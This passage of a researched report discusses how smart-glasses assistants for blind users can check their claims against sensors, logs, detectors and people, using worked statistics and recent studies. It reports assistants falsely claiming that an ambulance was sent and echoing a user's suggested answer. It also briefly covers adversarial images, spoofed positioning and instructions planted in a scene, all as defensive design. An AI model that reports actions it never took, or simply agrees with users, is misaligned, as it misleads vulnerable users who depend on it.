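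|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer's position in a street | 10 m | 5 m | 1.4 m a second | 3.6 seconds |
| Temperature of a pan on a lit hob | 20 °C | 5 °C | 2 °C a second | 7.5 seconds |
| Direction of a doorway from the wearer's head | 30° | 5° | 100° a second | 0.25 seconds |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show that one expiry time can't suit every reading. If a reply takes two seconds, the direction of the doorway expires long before the wearer hears it. The assistant can update the direction from the motion sensor just before speaking, or describe the doorway in a way that doesn't depend on where the wearer's head is facing, such as "beside the red noticeboard".

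A reading's lifetime must start when the sensor takes it, not when it reaches the model. Otherwise an old frame delayed by a slow server would count as new. The sensors' clocks must also agree. TIM received colour pictures 7.5 times a second and depth readings 5 times a second, so the depth reading closest to a picture could be up to a tenth of a second away from it. If the wearer's head was turning at 100 degrees a second, the two would be out of line by up to 10 degrees.

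For some readings, it is better to set an event as the expiry point than a fixed time. The strength printed on a box of tablets does not change while the wearer holds the box, so that reading should expire when the box leaves their hand. RegulAR's rule of keeping completed actions complete works for cracking an egg, which cannot be reversed, but is unsafe for anything that someone can undo. "The hob is off" should expire once the hob has been out of view long enough for somebody to switch it on.

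When a reading expires, the assistant should take a new one. If it can't, it should mark the value as unknown in both the prompt and the check. If the value is just left out, the model may assume a typical one.

### Matching a statement to a record of the action

The other safeguard applies to claims that someone has done something, such as the false report of an ambulance in the Dutch tests. An assistant may say that an action has happened only if a matching record exists.

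The record has to match the full strength of the statement, because an action such as calling for help has several stages:

| Statement | Record it requires |
|---|---|
| "I'm calling 112" | The phone has started to dial |
| "I've called 112" | The call connected |
| "I've sent them your location" | The emergency service's system confirmed that it received the location |
| "An ambulance is on its way" | The emergency service confirmed that it has sent one |

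Like a command to a robot's motors, a request to make a call shows only what the assistant tried to do. The call may have failed for lack of signal. The program that carries out the action should therefore record it, along with the time and outcome. If the language model could write this record, a false statement it made could later be mistaken for evidence.

If an assistant can place calls only through one program, and that program logs every attempt, an empty log proves that the assistant hasn't called. It can truthfully say "I haven't called 112", but the log doesn't support "nobody has called 112", since a bystander may have phoned.

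The check also has to recognise the same claim in different words. A filter that looks for "called" would miss "help is coming" or "they'll be there soon". For a few high-risk actions, such as emergency calls, payments and unlocking doors, a developer can avoid this problem by having a program select a fixed sentence based on the latest record, so that the model writes only the rest of the reply. The check must still cover the rest, since the model could add a reassuring sentence about the ambulance.

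## How much protection does a further check give, and when does it fail?

How much a check protects depends on how many false claims it catches and how many true ones it flags by mistake. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, 10% of them false, and a checker catches 80% of the false claims but also flags 5% of the true ones. These figures are assumptions, but the 10% is not far from the rates Hsu and colleagues measured in four newer vision-language models, which invented between 5.7% and 8.9% of the objects they reported.

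The checker flags 80 of the 100 false claims and 45 of the 900 true ones. It passes 20 false claims and 855 true ones, so 20/875 = 2.3% of the claims that reach the user are false. Of the 125 flagged claims, 45 (36%) are true. If *f* is the share of claims that are false, *c* the share of false claims the checker catches and *a* the share of true claims it flags, then

false share of passed claims = *f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]

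true share of flagged claims = (1 − *f*)*a* / [(1 − *f*)*a* + *fc*]

A developer might add a second checker of the same quality. Its value depends on whether it misses the same false claims as the first. The last column gives the chance that 20 claims that passed the check, about as many as four or five picture descriptions contain, include at least one error:

| Check | Claims flagged | True share of flagged claims | False share of passed claims | Chance of an error in 20 claims |
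|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 10% | 88% |
| One checker | 12.5% | 36% | 2.3% | 37% |
| Two independent checkers, either can flag | 18.4% | 48% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Two checkers, second catches 30% of what the first missed | 17.4% | 51% | 1.7% | 29% |
| Two independent checkers, both must flag | 6.6% | 3% | 3.9% | 54% |

The 37% comes from 1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁰, which assumes that errors in different claims are independent. In practice, one bad picture can make several claims false at once. Fewer answers then contain an error, but the ones with errors have more of them.

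A second checker always adds false alarms if either checker can flag a claim. For an entirely correct answer with five claims, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% with one checker and 40% with two. Requiring both to flag a claim nearly eliminates false alarms, but lets through more false claims than a single checker does.

False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags as models improve. If only 2% of claims are false, the same single checker cuts the error rate to 0.4%, but 75% of the claims it flags are true.

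### One cause, two mistakes

Two checkers are independent if the second is equally likely to miss a false claim whether or not the first missed it. This is rare, because a false claim that is hard for one checker to catch is often hard for another.

Suppose three quarters of the false claims come from sharp frames and a quarter from blurred ones. Each checker catches 95% of the false claims from sharp frames and 35% of those from blurred frames, which averages 80%. Even if nothing else links their errors, both checkers miss

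0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.65² = 10.8%

of the false claims. With full independence, they would both miss 0.20² = 4%. Nearly all the remaining errors come from blurred frames, so taking a sharp new photograph would help more than adding the second checker. With sharp frames throughout, one checker would miss only 5%.

In a shared failure, one cause misleads both the model and its checker, or two checkers at once. A model that checks its own answer uses the same picture, image encoder and training that produced the answer. A second model uses the same picture and may have learned from much of the same data. An object detector also uses the same picture, but its training is different. A motion sensor doesn't use the picture.

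Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers fail together:

both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) × √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

*m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker misses. *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. The share that both miss can never exceed the share that the better checker misses alone. If one checker misses 10% and the other 5%, both miss 0.5% of false claims if they are independent, but can both miss up to 5% if their misses are correlated. In the blurred-frame example, *ρ* is 0.42.

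### How much do models' errors overlap?

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge the same written claims, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. The judgments, read from the models' internal activity, had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family, which share a design and much of their training, and 0.26 between models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. A second way of reading the internal activity reversed this small difference, giving 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

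Overlap was higher on questions about pictures. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the correlation between models' results was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. By a statistical measure of overlap, the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the benchmark.

Putting these correlations into the formula, with two checkers that each miss 20% of false claims, gives a rough idea of what they would mean for an assistant:

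| Correlation | Source | Both miss, per 100 false claims | False share of passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 4 | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues, different families | 8 | 1.0% |
| 0.36 | Gorbett and colleagues, same family | 10 | 1.2% |
| 0.53 | Bugaud, different families | 12 | 1.5% |
| 0.67 | Bugaud, same family | 15 | 1.8% |

The first table's pessimistic case assumes that the second checker catches only 30% of what the first missed, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63. Bugaud's figures suggest that this is realistic for two vision-language models, but the comparison is loose because Bugaud measured correct answers to questions rather than misses on false claims.

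Making checkers more accurate can help more than making them more varied. With Gorbett and colleagues' correlations, replacing one of two checkers with one from a different family reduces the errors that both miss from 10 to 8 per 100. Raising both checkers' catch rates from 80% to 90%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces them to 4. The gain may be smaller in practice, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more on their wrong answers.

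A vote among many models can overrule the right answer. In Bugaud's tests, the best model was right but a weighted vote was wrong on 1.5% to 6.5% of questions. On one benchmark, where five of the 17 models belonged to the same family, voting raised accuracy only from 86.3% to 86.7%. At least one model was right on 95.1% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing among the models would have reached that accuracy.

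Other studies differ on how much variety helps. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on questions about photographs and found that they largely shared a few recurring kinds of failure. But *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found a low correlation between the errors of models with different architectures. It used college-level questions from many subjects, and differences in what the models know may make their errors vary more on these than on questions about what is on a table.

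Developers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two checkers a pair of opposite claims, such as "the hob is on" and "the hob is off". Exactly one is true, so if both checkers accept both claims, they share an error. If this happens in 6 of 100 pairs, both checkers accept at least 6% of the false claims. The true figure may be higher, because they may also both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as a correct verdict. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, these contradictions revealed 5% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the models and the method.

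### Can a model check itself?

Asking a model again can work if the model encoded the necessary evidence from the picture but didn't use it in its draft answer. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) distinguishes this from a failure in which the model's internal representation of the picture lacks that evidence. Asking again can't recover evidence that the encoder has lost.

CLOSE, the November 2026 method that asks a model about each object as the model writes, is a good test of self-checking. Models denied only about half of the objects they had invented, but Wang and Lai found that the probability of "yes" was still lower for an invented object than for a real one 90% to 95% of the time. However, a developer can't use one probability threshold for every model. Refusing 35% of mentions required a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so CLOSE ranks mentions instead.

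To catch inventions that a model confidently affirms, CLOSE uses four signals from the model's internal activity:

- how much the activity changes when a plain grey image replaces the picture
- how unusual the activity is compared with earlier mentions
- how far information from the picture has faded as the caption gets longer
- how undecided the model is about the next word

A small classifier learns from these signals without human labels. The 35% of mentions it rated riskiest included 68% to 82% of the invented objects that the model had confidently affirmed, but only 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model had also affirmed. Checking a model's internal activity can therefore catch some errors that can't be detected from its answers.

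The extra signals helped modestly. Qwen3-VL-8B's captions contained 313 invented objects, after excluding obvious scoring errors. When 20% of mentions were refused, self-questioning alone left 84 of these objects, while the full method left 67, or 79% fewer than the original 313. The full method also removed 3.9% of the real objects. These rates are close to those of the assumed checker, so the opening calculation is plausible for simple claims about objects.

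A check can also shift errors to objects it doesn't cover. When CLOSE checked only a benchmark's fixed list of objects, Qwen3-VL-8B replaced some blocked words with unlisted objects, and the number of invented unlisted objects rose from 153 to 210. Checking a much larger vocabulary reduced the total number of invented objects from 312 to 9, but also removed 24% of the real ones.

Repeating a question is a weaker check, because the model may repeat its mistake. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models followed paths in pictures and answered with a sequence of eight colours. Many wrong sequences were possible, but when two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time.

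An outside model may therefore be a better checker than the one that wrote the answer. *PROVE* (2026), which presents a method for checking answers about medical images, found that every model tested was worst at checking its own answers. GPT-5.4 was the best checker overall, so its advantage as an outside checker came partly from its strength as well as its independence. With two simpler checking methods, an outside model helped much less.

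### Detectors have their own blind spots

An object detector may be a more useful check than another language model because it tends to make different mistakes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that the errors of models that combine images and text correlated only weakly with those of conventional vision models. That study tested how well models name objects in photographs, so it doesn't show how often a detector would miss a particular model's false claims.

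Detectors can do badly on the objects a user needs help with. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, tested four detectors on photographs taken in forests, where a lost hat or glove could help searchers find a missing person. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects and for ranking correct boxes above false ones. Without special training, the detectors scored 54 to 58 for people but only 4 to 18 on average for belongings. For gloves, they scored 0.6 to 6.5.

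The detectors usually placed boxes on the belongings, but they couldn't reliably rank those boxes above false ones. A strict threshold would therefore reject many true claims about gloves, while a lenient one would support false claims. Training on forest photographs raised the average for belongings to between 37 and 55, so the detectors had struggled partly because such photographs were unfamiliar to them.

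A checker that flags too many true claims also makes the claims that pass less reliable. Suppose a detector still catches 80% of false claims about small objects but flags 40% of true ones. If 10% of claims are false, 82% of the flagged claims are true, and 3.6% of the claims that pass are false, up from 2.3%.

A detector's results also depend on how the query is worded. When Kim and colleagues asked the detector GLIP to find only people, it scored 48.6. Adding "gloves" to the query raised its score for people to 58.7 on the same pictures. Only OWLv2, which encodes each name separately, was stable. An assistant that sends several claims to a detector in one query may therefore get a different verdict than if it had sent them one by one. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) measured a similar effect with different names for the same object. Grounding DINO averaged 75 across equivalent wordings, but would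 have scored 84 if the best wording had been chosen with hindsight.

The newer detection method in *Partition, Refine, and Detect* (2026) still misses tiny objects from categories it wasn't trained to locate, and it makes false detections in crowded scenes. Smart-glasses footage often includes both conditions, for example when a wearer looks for a particular key in a full drawer.

Some apparent detector errors are gaps in the reference labels. In *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines*, Yen (2026) combined a language model that names objects with a detector that locates them. The system found only 38.7% of the labelled objects in 5,000 photographs. However, about two thirds to three quarters of the boxes counted as failures contained a real object that was missing from the benchmark's labels. A developer who estimates a checker's error rates from such labels could reject a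 good detector or choose the wrong threshold.

### Training a model to locate objects

Building a detector's skill into the language model might remove the need for a separate check. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested this idea with three language models in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* They trained versions of each model with and without two extra tasks: matching a description to a region of a picture, and writing captions that include each object's coordinates.

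They then measured the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. These are the results for a set of photographs with 365 kinds of labelled object:

| Language model | Ordinary training | With both location tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 12.4% | 12.6% |

On more familiar photographs, the differences were even smaller and went in both directions. Adding the caption task to the first task clearly improved the models' ability to locate objects, but didn't reduce hallucination to a similar degree. Making the models write coordinates in their captions helped slightly, but the captions mentioned fewer real objects. One model invented a woman in a painting and gave coordinates for her. The coordinates were not an independent check, because the model had produced them from the same mistaken reading.

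Geigle and colleagues trained on less data than many developers use, and they didn't rule out a benefit at larger scale. A later paper, *iVGR* (2026), gives some reason for optimism. It found that a model trained to reason with object locations could apply that skill in ordinary text reasoning, without writing out coordinates. That result is about reasoning over detailed pictures, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding about invented objects in captions.

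When Ren and colleagues used a separate detector as the assistant answered, captions with an invented object became much less common. The 2024 study is not evidence against this method. For now, there is better evidence for checking a model's claims with a detector than for relying on location training to prevent false ones.

### Using a different sensor

A sensor that doesn't depend on the picture should share fewer causes of error with the model. For example, a blurred frame might lead a model to wrongly report a left turn, but the blur wouldn't affect a motion sensor. The size of this advantage is uncertain because none of the overlap studies above compared a model with a different kind of sensor.

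Different sensors can still fail in the same place. Among similar tall buildings, a model may confuse one street with another while reflected satellite signals shift the measured position by a block. If both errors lead to the same wrong street, they will seem to confirm each other.

*Breaking Déjà Vu* (Waheed, Milford and colleagues, 2026) tested a check on location that uses only pictures. A place-recognition program found the stored photograph that best matched the current one, and a vision-language model then judged whether both showed the same place. With Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-4.1 as the checker, the share of accepted matches that were correct rose from about 75% to 91%, while correct matches overall fell by about one percentage point.

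These models still accepted about 29% of the false matches on average. Gemini accepted 12% in a collection of San Francisco photographs but 59% in one dominated by repetitive city buildings. A satellite fix may distinguish places that look the same in pictures, as with the two identical coffee shops.

Waheed and colleagues also found that conventional checks had accepted 99% of the false matches that fooled the vision-language models. This overlap is weak evidence that the checks and the models fail for the same reasons, because the conventional checks accepted most false matches anyway. At the thresholds that best balanced accuracy and coverage, each accepted between 57% and 100% of them, depending on the method and the photographs. A check that accepts everything will accept every false match that another check misses, even if their errors have no common cause.

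### When someone interferes on purpose

The calculations so far use average catch rates for ordinary mistakes. Someone trying to deceive an assistant can look for cases that its checker misses, so a catch rate of 80% in normal use is a poor guide to how well the checker protects against deliberate interference.

If a label is false, a text recogniser may not catch the vision-language model's error, because both read the same words correctly. A barcode and product record may show that the package is a different product, and an object detector can show whether the text is on the object or on a poster behind it. If text in the scene contains an instruction, the assistant should treat it as something the camera recorded, not as a request from the user.

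A false positioning signal can make a satellite receiver report the wrong place. A map won't reveal this if the false position is on a real street. Motion data can reveal a sudden jump. If the reported position moves 400 metres in ten seconds while the motion sensor records a slow walk, one of them is wrong. A gradual shift is harder to catch this way, because small motion errors also add up over time. A street sign, a recognised landmark or a separate radio positioning system can provide a new location to compare with the receiver's.

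Someone may also alter an image so that it looks nearly the same to a person but makes the model's encoder produce misleading numbers. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) found that such changes disturbed the encoding of every picture tested, whether or not the final description was wrong. Defences that examine only the pixels or the encoder are therefore probably not enough. The language prior protected some simple pictures, such as birds and beds, but not cluttered scenes.

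None of the altered images in that study made the model produce the attacker's exact target sentence. Counting only exact matches would have given a success rate of zero and left out other false descriptions. A photograph from another camera or a depth reading could help a grounded assistant, provided the interference hadn't affected that check too.

Interference can also be accidental, as with the wake phrase at Meta's Connect demonstration. A second pair of glasses would have been a poor backup because, according to Bosworth, every pair in the building depended on the same overloaded server.

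### What checking costs

The best-documented drawback is delay. In Waheed and colleagues' test, the four vision-language models took between 0.5 and 6.9 seconds to check each location, while conventional methods took less than 0.15 seconds. A pedestrian walks nearly ten metres in 6.9 seconds. The most accurate checker was also the slowest, and the researchers considered these models too slow to check every location in real time.

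CLOSE adds much less time because it reuses the model's earlier processing of the picture. It increased Qwen3-VL-8B's total time by only about 7% on ordinary photographs. However, that test used long captions, and a user who asks a short question may notice even a small fixed delay.

Checking claims one at a time multiplies the wait. Five checks of half a second each take 2.5 seconds in sequence, or about half a second if a server has the extra computing capacity to run them together. *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (2025) proposes using small classifiers to judge each statement from the word probabilities that the model produced while writing. This takes less computation because it avoids another pass through a large model, but the evidence again comes from the model that may have made the mistake.

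These timings are little help in estimating battery life, because Waheed and colleagues ran their local models on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre processor too large for a pair of glasses. Running a detector on a phone drains the phone's battery, but sending full-size photographs to a server also takes power, for the radio. A developer would have to measure both on the actual device, along with the power used to keep extra sensors on.

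The choice of checker also affects privacy. If a second company's model checks the answer, that company may receive the photograph, including any faces, letters or medicines in it. A detector running on the phone avoids sending the picture elsewhere. Motion and position sensors can check some claims without another photograph, but a stored location history can reveal where someone lives, works or receives medical care.

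## What should an assistant say when model and sensor disagree?

When a checker contradicts a draft answer, the assistant can respond in several ways:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the draft silently | The sensor is clearly the better source for this kind of claim, and the user hasn't heard the mistake | The draft has "turn right", but the measured heading makes it a left turn |
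| State the uncertainty | A partial answer is still useful | "The shirt is light blue or lavender" |
| Look again | Blur, glare or a bad angle probably caused the disagreement | "Turn the bottle a little to the right" |
| Ask the user | The user can feel, hear or remember something that would settle it | "Is the bottle square or round?" |
| Hand over to a person | A mistake could do serious harm and someone is available | A sighted interpreter reads the dose |
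| Decline | Nothing available can settle the question | "I can't read the strength on this label" |

Silently correcting the model's answer to match the sensor is quickest, but it hides the disagreement, so the user gets no hint if the sensor is wrong. If the user has already heard the mistake, they may be acting on it, so the assistant should announce the change: "I was wrong about the turn. Go left."

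### Weighing a wrong answer against no answer

A simple rule is to answer only if

chance of error × cost of a wrong answer < cost of no answer

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks involves the same trade-off, but here the user's situation determines how bad each outcome is.

Suppose a vision-language model identifies a shirt as light blue, but a colour measurement suggests lavender. Suppose the model also reads a medicine label as 100 mg, but a text recogniser reads 200 mg. In each case, the assistant weighs the evidence and favours one answer, which has a 10% chance of being wrong.

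To compare the responses, let the effort of taking another photograph cost 1 point. A wrong shirt colour costs 10 points and no answer costs 3. A wrong dose costs 1,000 points and no answer costs 20. Another photograph settles the matter 80% of the time, with a 0.5% chance of error, and otherwise leaves things as they were. Asking a sighted person costs 10 points in waiting and lost privacy, and that person is wrong 0.2% of the time. The expected costs are:

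| Response | Shirt colour | Medicine label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 1.0 | 100 |
| Take another photograph | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Hand over to a person | 10.0 | 12 |
| Decline | 3.0 | 20 |

If the new photograph doesn't help, the assistant chooses the remaining option with the lowest expected loss: it answers the question about the shirt and hands over the one about the medicine. For the label, the expected loss of taking a new photograph is therefore 1 + 0.8 × 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.4.

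The assistant should therefore name the shirt's colour straight away but ask for another photograph of the medicine label. Answering is better than declining if the chance of error is below 30% for the shirt (3/10) and below 2% for the medicine (20/1,000). If the shirt is for a job interview and a wrong colour loses 50 points, the expected loss is 5 points for answering now and 1.8 for asking for another photograph.

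All these costs are invented, and a real assistant rarely knows the actual ones. The user can help by explaining what the answer is for. In *Say It My Way* (2026), 11 blind people practised this with the photo-description app Be My AI. One participant wanted to know whether it was wet outside because she was deciding whether to wear high heels to a concert. Most liked stating their purpose, though several found it more natural just to ask a question.

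### How a robot can decide when to ask

The rule also needs a reliable estimate of the chance of error, which a model's own probabilities don't provide. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns these probabilities into a shortlist containing the right answer at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a robot planner from Princeton University and Google DeepMind.

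For example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Before the robot goes into use, the developers calibrate KnowNo:

1. They collect example situations and label the right action in each.
2. A language model scores the possible actions from 0 to 1. The misfit of an example is 1 minus the score of its right action.
3. They sort the misfits from smallest to largest. With *N* examples and an accepted failure rate ε, the cut-off *q* is the misfit at position (*N* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

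The robot then follows these steps in each new situation:

1. The model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible actions. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model scores all five, and the program keeps those that score at least 1 − *q*.
3. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

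With 19 examples and a failure rate of 15%, the cut-off is the 17th smallest misfit. If that misfit is 0.8, the program keeps every action that scores at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the program keeps both and the robot asks. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.05, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

The method works because a new situation from the same source as the examples is equally likely to rank anywhere among them by misfit. It has 20 possible ranks, so it has a 17/20, or 85%, chance of falling within the first 17. This guarantees that the shortlist contains the right action at least 85% of the time. To make the guarantee hold for one fixed set of examples, Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the cut-off to give 99% confidence. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest score in each.

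The guarantee holds even with a poor model, which leads to longer shortlists and more questions. In a kitchen task, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and would have asked in 86% with GPT-3.5, with similar planning success. The guarantee is an average, so a rare kind of request could fail much more often than 15% of the time.

In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person whose preferences it only partly knew. Its plans were right in 76% of trials, just above the 75% target, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. It asked often, at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, though a simpler method with the same planning success asked at 72% of steps.

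KnowNo's guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the action. The kitchen robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed 76% of its tasks.

A grounded assistant's most important assumption is that the text description of the scene is correct. If an object detector labels a metal bowl as plastic, the robot's shortlist may contain only one action, a dangerous one, and the robot will carry it out without asking.

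Later work addresses some of these limits. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calibrates a vision-language model that judges a robot's possible actions from camera observations, so the model's misreadings of the scene can affect the cut-off. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) extends the method to detecting and classifying objects, and produces shorter shortlists. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner itself to produce shorter shortlists, so the robot asks for help less often.

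A shortlist of two options doesn't show why both remain. The assistant should ask the user about the bowls, but it should get another photograph of a blurred label. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work that separates ambiguous requests from difficult ones. It also cautions that when a task has many steps, new situations are less likely to resemble the examples.

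An assistant could use the same method for the medicine label, with possible doses as the options and the 2% from the cost rule as the failure rate. It would need at least 49 labelled photographs, because with fewer the method can't exclude any option. The 2% would apply to all labels, including those where the assistant doesn't give a single dose. If half the labels leave one dose on the shortlist and all the failures are in that half, 4% of the doses the assistant gives will be wrong. A developer who wants only 2% of those doses to be wrong should set a stricter rate and measure the result.

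### Looking again

Whether another photograph helps depends on the angle. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2026), in *More Views, More Problems?*, used a camera on a robot arm to photograph tools from above and from many points around them. They had vision-language models describe each view and scored the descriptions against reference texts.

When the open model Qwen 2.5 VL described real tools, the best view scored higher than the view from above for up to 70% of them. For example, it called tweezers "metal tongs" from above but identified them correctly from a better angle. The result shows how much a well-chosen view could help, but an assistant would need another way to find that view, because the researchers chose it using reference texts that an assistant wouldn't have.

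The average score across all views was often lower than the score for the view from above. A user who moves the camera at random may therefore get a worse picture.

Tavella and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 merge the descriptions from all angles. This sometimes added correct detail, turning "red and yellow pliers" into "insulated combination pliers". It worked poorly for 3D-printed copies of the tools, which lacked the usual colours and textures. A wing nut, for example, was described as a "black three-blade boat propeller". An assistant should therefore look for one view that settles the question and be wary of merging several doubtful descriptions into one that sounds confident.

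In everyday use, another photograph often helps. Participants in *Say It My Way* recorded 363 conversations with Be My AI in a diary. When the information they needed was missing or unreadable, often because it was text on packaging, more photographs solved the problem in 66% of cases. One participant photographed a bottle from many angles and distances and asked the app how to improve the picture, but never got a clear one.

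An assistant that asks for another photograph should tell the user how to move. In *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), blind users of Seeing AI said the app announced which edges of a document were visible but not which way to move. They wanted instructions such as "rotate right", especially for round bottles.

### Asking the user

The user may know something the camera can't show. Ghita, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Navigation for Indoor Object Search Under Uncertainty*, tested how much a hint such as "It should be next to the bed" helps a program find objects in simulated homes. The program used a small vision-language model to rank landmarks by how likely the object was to be near them. The researchers ran 1,817 searches under each of four conditions:

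| Guidance | Objects found | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 15.1 m |
| One accurate hint at a random moment | 87.8% | 10.6 m |
| Up to three hints when the search went badly | 87.0% | 12.5 m |
| The same, with some unreliable hints | 86.6% | 12.5 m |

The hints helped even when some were unreliable. But another program supplied them using a map of each home's true layout. The accurate hint always named the landmark nearest the object, which a person looking for lost keys often can't do.

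It is also unclear why the hints worked. Ghita and colleagues attribute the gain to better rankings of the landmarks. But in the third condition, the program's success rate rose by eight points even though, by their measure, it never switched to a different landmark after a hint.

An assistant can avoid asking the user some questions by checking its own evidence first. Taioli (2026) developed an agent that searches for a particular object, such as one picture among several in a house. When it detects a possible match, it queries its vision model about details such as colour and material, and asks the user only if it is still uncertain.

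Users can also be wrong. Taioli added up to three mistakes to each set of written directions, such as changing "right" to "left", and found that navigation programs' success rate fell by up to 25%. The assistant should therefore treat a user's answer as evidence and compare it with the measured heading or visible landmarks.

When a user's question suggests an answer, the assistant may repeat it without checking, which can look like confirmation. In *Say It My Way*, Be My AI read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, and the user asked whether it was actually $69.99. The app then gave the right price, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had read the label again or just agreed. A safer design would read the price again from a new crop of the picture, without including the user's suggestion in the prompt. An assistant can also repeat its own mistake when challenged, as Be My AI did when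 one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants objected to it calling a white cane a "hiking pole".

### How people check answers themselves

Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the United States in 2023 about how they verify the output of visual assistance apps. Many had first tested the apps on familiar things to learn which mistakes to expect. They then used several kinds of evidence:

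- Touch and sound: one person knew from the fabric that a shirt was the lavender one, although Seeing AI had called it light blue. Another could tell some canned foods apart by shaking them.
- Other apps and devices: people scanned a letter twice with different tools. This didn't always settle the matter, as when one app reported a clock and another a hat.
- Practical tests: a school employee rang the office extension that Be My AI had read out and reached a counsellor's line instead.
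- Sighted people: participants asked friends or family about important matters, and sometimes put a quick question to whoever was nearby.

An assistant could ask users to make these checks. Most users holding a bottle can report its shape, and someone who owns two similar shirts may know that one has a rougher weave. The interviews don't show how many errors such checks catch, because people could describe only the errors they had noticed. The interviews also predate the current generation of assistants.

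Touch does little to help a blind user check a printed dose. *More Than Just Access* (2026), a later interview study, points out that blind users have the least basis for independent judgment when that judgment matters most. One participant caught a wrong measurement only because he already knew the subject.

### Showing where descriptions differ

Comparing several answers takes time, especially with a screen reader, which reads text aloud in order. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that does part of the work. It asks GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe the same picture three times each, then presents the nine descriptions in one of three ways:

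- A list contains all nine in full.
- A combined description includes the alternatives, such as a table top that is "marble or glass or wood". It can add how many descriptions support each one.
- A summary groups the details into agreements, disagreements and those that only one model mentioned.

Fifteen blind and low-vision people looked for unreliable claims about nine difficult pictures. Each saw three pictures with a single description, three with the list, and three with the combined description and summary together:

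| | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or unverifiable claims flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined description and summary as with a single description. They made more mistakes in total, but mistakes were a smaller share of the factual claims they flagged.

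The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. The results don't show what share of the errors people missed. When all the models make the same mistake, the summary lists it under agreements, which could make a user more confident in that mistake.

The fall in perceived reliability makes sense for these pictures, which the researchers chose because they were hard to describe. A good warning should lower trust in false descriptions while leaving trust in accurate ones largely intact, and testing that would require easy pictures as well. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map just because some models had left it out.

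Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best, and 13 found the full list too much to take in. One participant thought a single description of a chart was very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although it had among the most factual errors. If an assistant expresses doubt only sometimes, users may take its other statements as certain, so its hedges have to match where it makes mistakes.

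### Handing over to a person

Some services already let users ask a person to check an AI model's description. The company Aira connects blind and low-vision people with trained visual interpreters through a phone camera. Its app includes Access AI, which describes photographs and answers questions about them. According to Aira's *In Case You Missed It*, a user can select Aira Verify to send the photographs and the conversation to an interpreter, who checks the answer. Verification is free, while a live call uses paid minutes unless an offer covers it. Pratt Institute's *Assistive Technology* (2026) also describes Aira Verify.

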